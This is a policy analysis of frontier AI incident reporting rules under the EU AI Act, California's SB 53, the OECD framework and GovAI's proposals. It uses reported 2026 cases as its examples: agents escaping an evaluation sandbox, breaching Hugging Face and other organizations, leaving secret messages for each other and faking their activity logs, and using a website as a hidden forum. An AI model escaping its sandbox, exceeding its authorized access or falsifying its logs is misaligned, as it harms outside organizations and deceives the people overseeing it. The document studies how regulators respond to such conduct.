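AI changes quickly, so a definition that governments agree on now may fit later systems poorly. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. People can also disagree about what a definition means. Agarwal and Nene suggest that a lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright in training AI models may not fit the OECD's definition. Yet Perset and Aranda, who wrote that definition, count such infringement as an incident.

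The editors of the AI Incident Database expect disagreements of this kind, so they host several taxonomies instead of choosing one. But a taxonomy is useful for comparison only if someone applies it consistently, and Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database.

Categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the technologies in use before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now place most incidents under "other". Revising the categories would make newer records harder to compare with older ones.

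Incidents that involve several AI systems may already be a problem for the EU. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system causes an incident in a single occurrence. The paper describes pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and raised prices without explicit coordination. It also cites a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers had the company's Claude model carry out the work as separate tasks that each looked harmless.

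Under the Commission's draft, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it. Suppose 20 pricing systems push each other's prices up. Removing any one of them might make little difference, in which case none would count as a cause, even though together they caused the increase. The draft accepts indirect causes, but in each of its examples a single system influences a human decision.

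A weakness of the fuel example is that higher prices are not among the AI Act's four kinds of harm. Even with a better account of causation, they would not be reportable unless legislators also expanded the list.

The OECD's definition handles interacting AI systems better than the EU's. It covers harm from "one or more AI systems" and from a series of events, while the AI Act refers to "an AI system". Supporters of harmonization can therefore argue that adopting the OECD's definition as the common one would fix part of the problem critics have found.

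A more general reply relies on Sidhu and colleagues' distinction between taxonomies, which can usefully differ, and legal definitions, which cause friction when they do. This distinction works well for sorting incidents already recorded, but it helps less with deciding what to record, because nobody can later reclassify an event that never entered the database. Sidhu and colleagues themselves list whether to standardize definitions as an open problem.

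Regular review can keep a definition from becoming outdated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, taking international standards into account. But this review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident", so California is better prepared to update which companies must report than which events they must report.

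An international definition would be harder to revise, because once governments had written it into their laws, each legislature would have to act again. This weakens the OECD's argument for aligning early. If governments aligned on a definition that soon needed replacing, they would have to go through the change twice. The risk is smaller for a voluntary reporting form, which an authority may be able to revise without new legislation.

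## One incident under several rules, and proposals for mutual recognition

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

California did not require a report. State officials said the incident fell below the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets SB 53, the state's AI law, the same way.

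SB 53's clause on deception probably comes closest to applying. METR, a research non-profit that investigated the incident, found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law covers such behaviour only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A cybersecurity evaluation is not obviously a test of deception, so whether the clause applies probably depends on how much the episode increased catastrophic risk.

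Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. This is plausible because SB 1047's definition of an incident included some events that raised the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill. After the breach, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, including its cybersecurity protections during model development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

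### The AI Office's requests for information

OpenAI notified the AI Office. By 31 July the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and with Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organizations during testing, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

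OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to press reports that Constantin (2026) summarizes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Formal requests carry more weight because the AI Office can fine a provider that ignores one or gives incomplete or misleading answers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

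In November the Commission asked for more detail. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission was still asking for these basic facts four months after the breach, which suggests that it had learned fairly little from notification.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. That is a separate obligation, so the Commission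 could penalize OpenAI without deciding whether the breach was a serious incident.

### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI's notification does not show that it was required to notify. According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company can therefore report an event and still argue later that it was not required to do so.

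Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, think the duty to report was unclear even in this case. They reason that the attack arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists, not even serious harm to property. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

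The two articles may be closer than their conclusions suggest, since Fischer and Presta cite Bastians and Herbosch for their doubt about the definition. The case for a duty to report is fairly strong if one accepts the Commission's guidelines. Otherwise, it probably has to rest on serious harm to property, which depends on how much damage the agents did. An equally alarming later intrusion that left its target's systems intact might not qualify.

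Constantin reports a broader objection from some lawyers, who think the AI Act's exemption for research activities puts testing outside its scope. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both broke out during tests. If the lawyers are right, the definition of a serious incident would not matter in these cases, and a common definition would not help unless it came with a common rule on testing.

### RubyGems and other unreported cases

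OpenAI filed no formal EU report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. In September 2026, independent security researchers disclosed that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

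OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly, because the company reported only the Hugging Face breach, which seems to be its most serious known incident.

Whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems episode depends on disputed facts. If OpenAI's account is correct, the agents did nothing that the AI Act would treat as a serious incident. If the researchers are correct, the episode was at least a near miss, but the Act does not require companies to report near misses either. The AI Office would still have good reason to want to know which account is true, and OpenAI holds much of the evidence.

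Other companies and governments have had similar problems. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

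### What harmonization would have changed

If California and the EU had both adopted the OECD's reporting format before July 2026, OpenAI could have given the AI Office a more complete and comparable account of the Hugging Face breach, particularly if the AI Office had made the optional fields mandatory. The Commission might not have needed to ask some of its later questions. California would still have received nothing, because its officials did not think the event met the state's threshold.

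A common threshold would have had a larger effect, but whether it required more or less reporting would have depended on which threshold governments chose. If the EU had adopted California's definition, OpenAI would have had no duty to tell the AI Office about the breach, though it might have done so anyway, since it told the public. If California had adopted the OECD's definition of an AI incident as its threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report in both places, because that definition covers damage to a company.

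Governments negotiating a common threshold might well end up closer to California's. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the beginning of 2027, uses essentially the same definition as California's SB 53, as does New York's RAISE Act, according to Fischer and Presta, who write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. Three large American states would then share a definition that has not yet clearly required anyone to report any of the incidents that prompted calls for harmonization.

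The RubyGems case is harder because even a broad reporting threshold might not have led to a report. A company has to know what its agents did before it can decide whether an event qualifies, and OpenAI said it could not confirm the most serious allegation. Better records of the agents' actions might have helped more than a better definition of an incident.

### GovAI's proposals

GovAI would change the threshold itself. It argues that the public learned about the recent incidents only because researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies they breached disclosed them, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Its brief makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

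1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
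7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The proposal on near misses fits how some researchers, including Wei and Heim, already use the word "incident". But a legislature would have to specify which harms a company must have nearly caused. If California only added near misses to SB 53, a developer might still argue that the Hugging Face breach was not close to meeting the law's threshold for catastrophic harm. The change would reliably cover such breaches only if the law also named them, for instance by requiring a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system.

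The proposal on training, evaluation and internal use would matter most in the EU, where it could settle the dispute over the research exemption. California already receives some information about internal use. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, usually every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But these risk assessments do not replace reports of actual incidents. An amendment to SB 53 also exempted the assessments from the bill's public disclosure rules, and the summaries are confidential, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly.

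Several of the other recommendations address what happened after the breaches. OpenAI allowed an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI notes that such voluntary investigations were limited in scope and left important questions unanswered. EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. The recommendations on tracing agents and preserving data would have helped in the RubyGems case, where the company and the researchers disagreed about what the agents had tried to do.

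These proposals would increase the number of reports, and authorities would need staff to read them. GovAI's approach would also leave companies filing duplicate reports wherever two governments adopted it. Mutual recognition is meant to reduce that duplication.

### How mutual recognition works

Under mutual recognition, each authority accepts a report that satisfies the other's rules as satisfying its own. The rules remain different. Governments setting up such an arrangement have to settle three matters:

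- **Who judges equivalence.** A legislature could name the foreign rules it accepts, or a regulator could compare them with its own and decide. Someone also has to check again when either side changes its law.
- **Which reports count.** An authority might accept every report made under the other's rules, or only reports on certain harms or from certain companies. It also has to decide whether a late or incomplete report counts.
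- **What the second authority receives.** It could get a full copy, a short notice, a summary at the end of the year, or nothing.

The last choice is easy to neglect. If Australia had agreed to accept reports made to the AI Office, a developer could have satisfied Australian law by reporting an attack on an Australian government website only to that office. Unless the AI Office forwarded the report promptly, Australia would have been no better informed than it was by an email to a public inbox.

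SB 53 provides for one-way recognition. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal document must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to use this route, California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and treats a breach of the federal standard as a breach of SB 53. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops being equivalent.

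The provision establishes who judges equivalence and sets a sensible minimum standard. However, the federal rule need not require any report to the state, so California may receive none. The provision also covers only federal rules, so a report to the AI Office or to New York would not count. California may have little to designate for now, since no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta.

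OpenAI proposed a broader approach in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, while legislators were still considering SB 53. It asked California to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Because this would have recognized a company's commitments rather than its reports, a developer could have satisfied California by signing the code, even if the code did not require it to report a particular event.

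Recognition differs from preemption, in which one government's rule displaces another's. SB 53 itself preempts city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. California could choose not to recognize a federal standard weaker than SB 53, but it could not opt out if that standard preempted state law.

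The EU has been seeking common rules rather than recognition of American reports. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the EU was pursuing global AI governance through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach are often international and likely to recur.

### How recognition can lose reports

The effect of recognition depends on whether an authority accepts a report or compliance with another rule. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in one year that it must report under EU law, and only three also meet California's threshold.

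If the AI Office accepts California reports, the developer sends it copies of the three reports written for California and writes the other seven for the EU. The AI Office still learns about all ten incidents, and the developer writes three fewer reports. But if the AI Office treats compliance with SB 53 as compliance with the AI Act, the developer must send three reports to California and nothing more to the EU. The other seven incidents then go unreported, even though neither government has changed its definition and the developer has broken no law.

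The EU and California definitions only partly overlap, so California could also lose reports if it accepted compliance with EU law, such as reports of models deceiving their developers. SB 53's equivalence test guards against this if the Office of Emergency Services compares thresholds as well as forms and deadlines.

One partial solution is to follow the AI Act's treatment of medical devices. The Act relies on the EU's medical device rules for most failures and requires separate reports only for rights infringements that those rules would miss. An agreement between California and the EU could do the same, though it might need so many exceptions that much of the duplicate reporting would remain.

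American states with nearly identical definitions would find it easier to recognize each other's reports. The main drawback would be delay. If New York accepted reports on California's 15-day schedule instead of its own 72-hour limit, it could learn of an incident 12 days later. The states could avoid this by both accepting a single report, due by the shorter deadline.

### The common format for financial incidents

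Financial regulators have tried a more modest approach to the same problem. A cyberattack on an international bank can require reports to several authorities, each with its own form. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE). FIRE provides common fields for the report, the incident, its impact and its closure, and covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks. A bank can send an initial report and update it as it learns more.

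FIRE leaves reporting thresholds and deadlines to each authority, as the OECD's AI framework does. Every authority still receives its own report, so FIRE avoids the losses that mutual recognition can cause. It can save banks considerable work because many of their regulators already require incident reports. Developers of AI models have fewer reporting duties, so a common format would probably save them less.

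Authorities may use all, part or none of the format. British financial regulators took the Board's work on FIRE into account when they proposed new incident reporting rules in December 2024. This shows that a common format can influence national rules, but not that regulators will adopt the same form.
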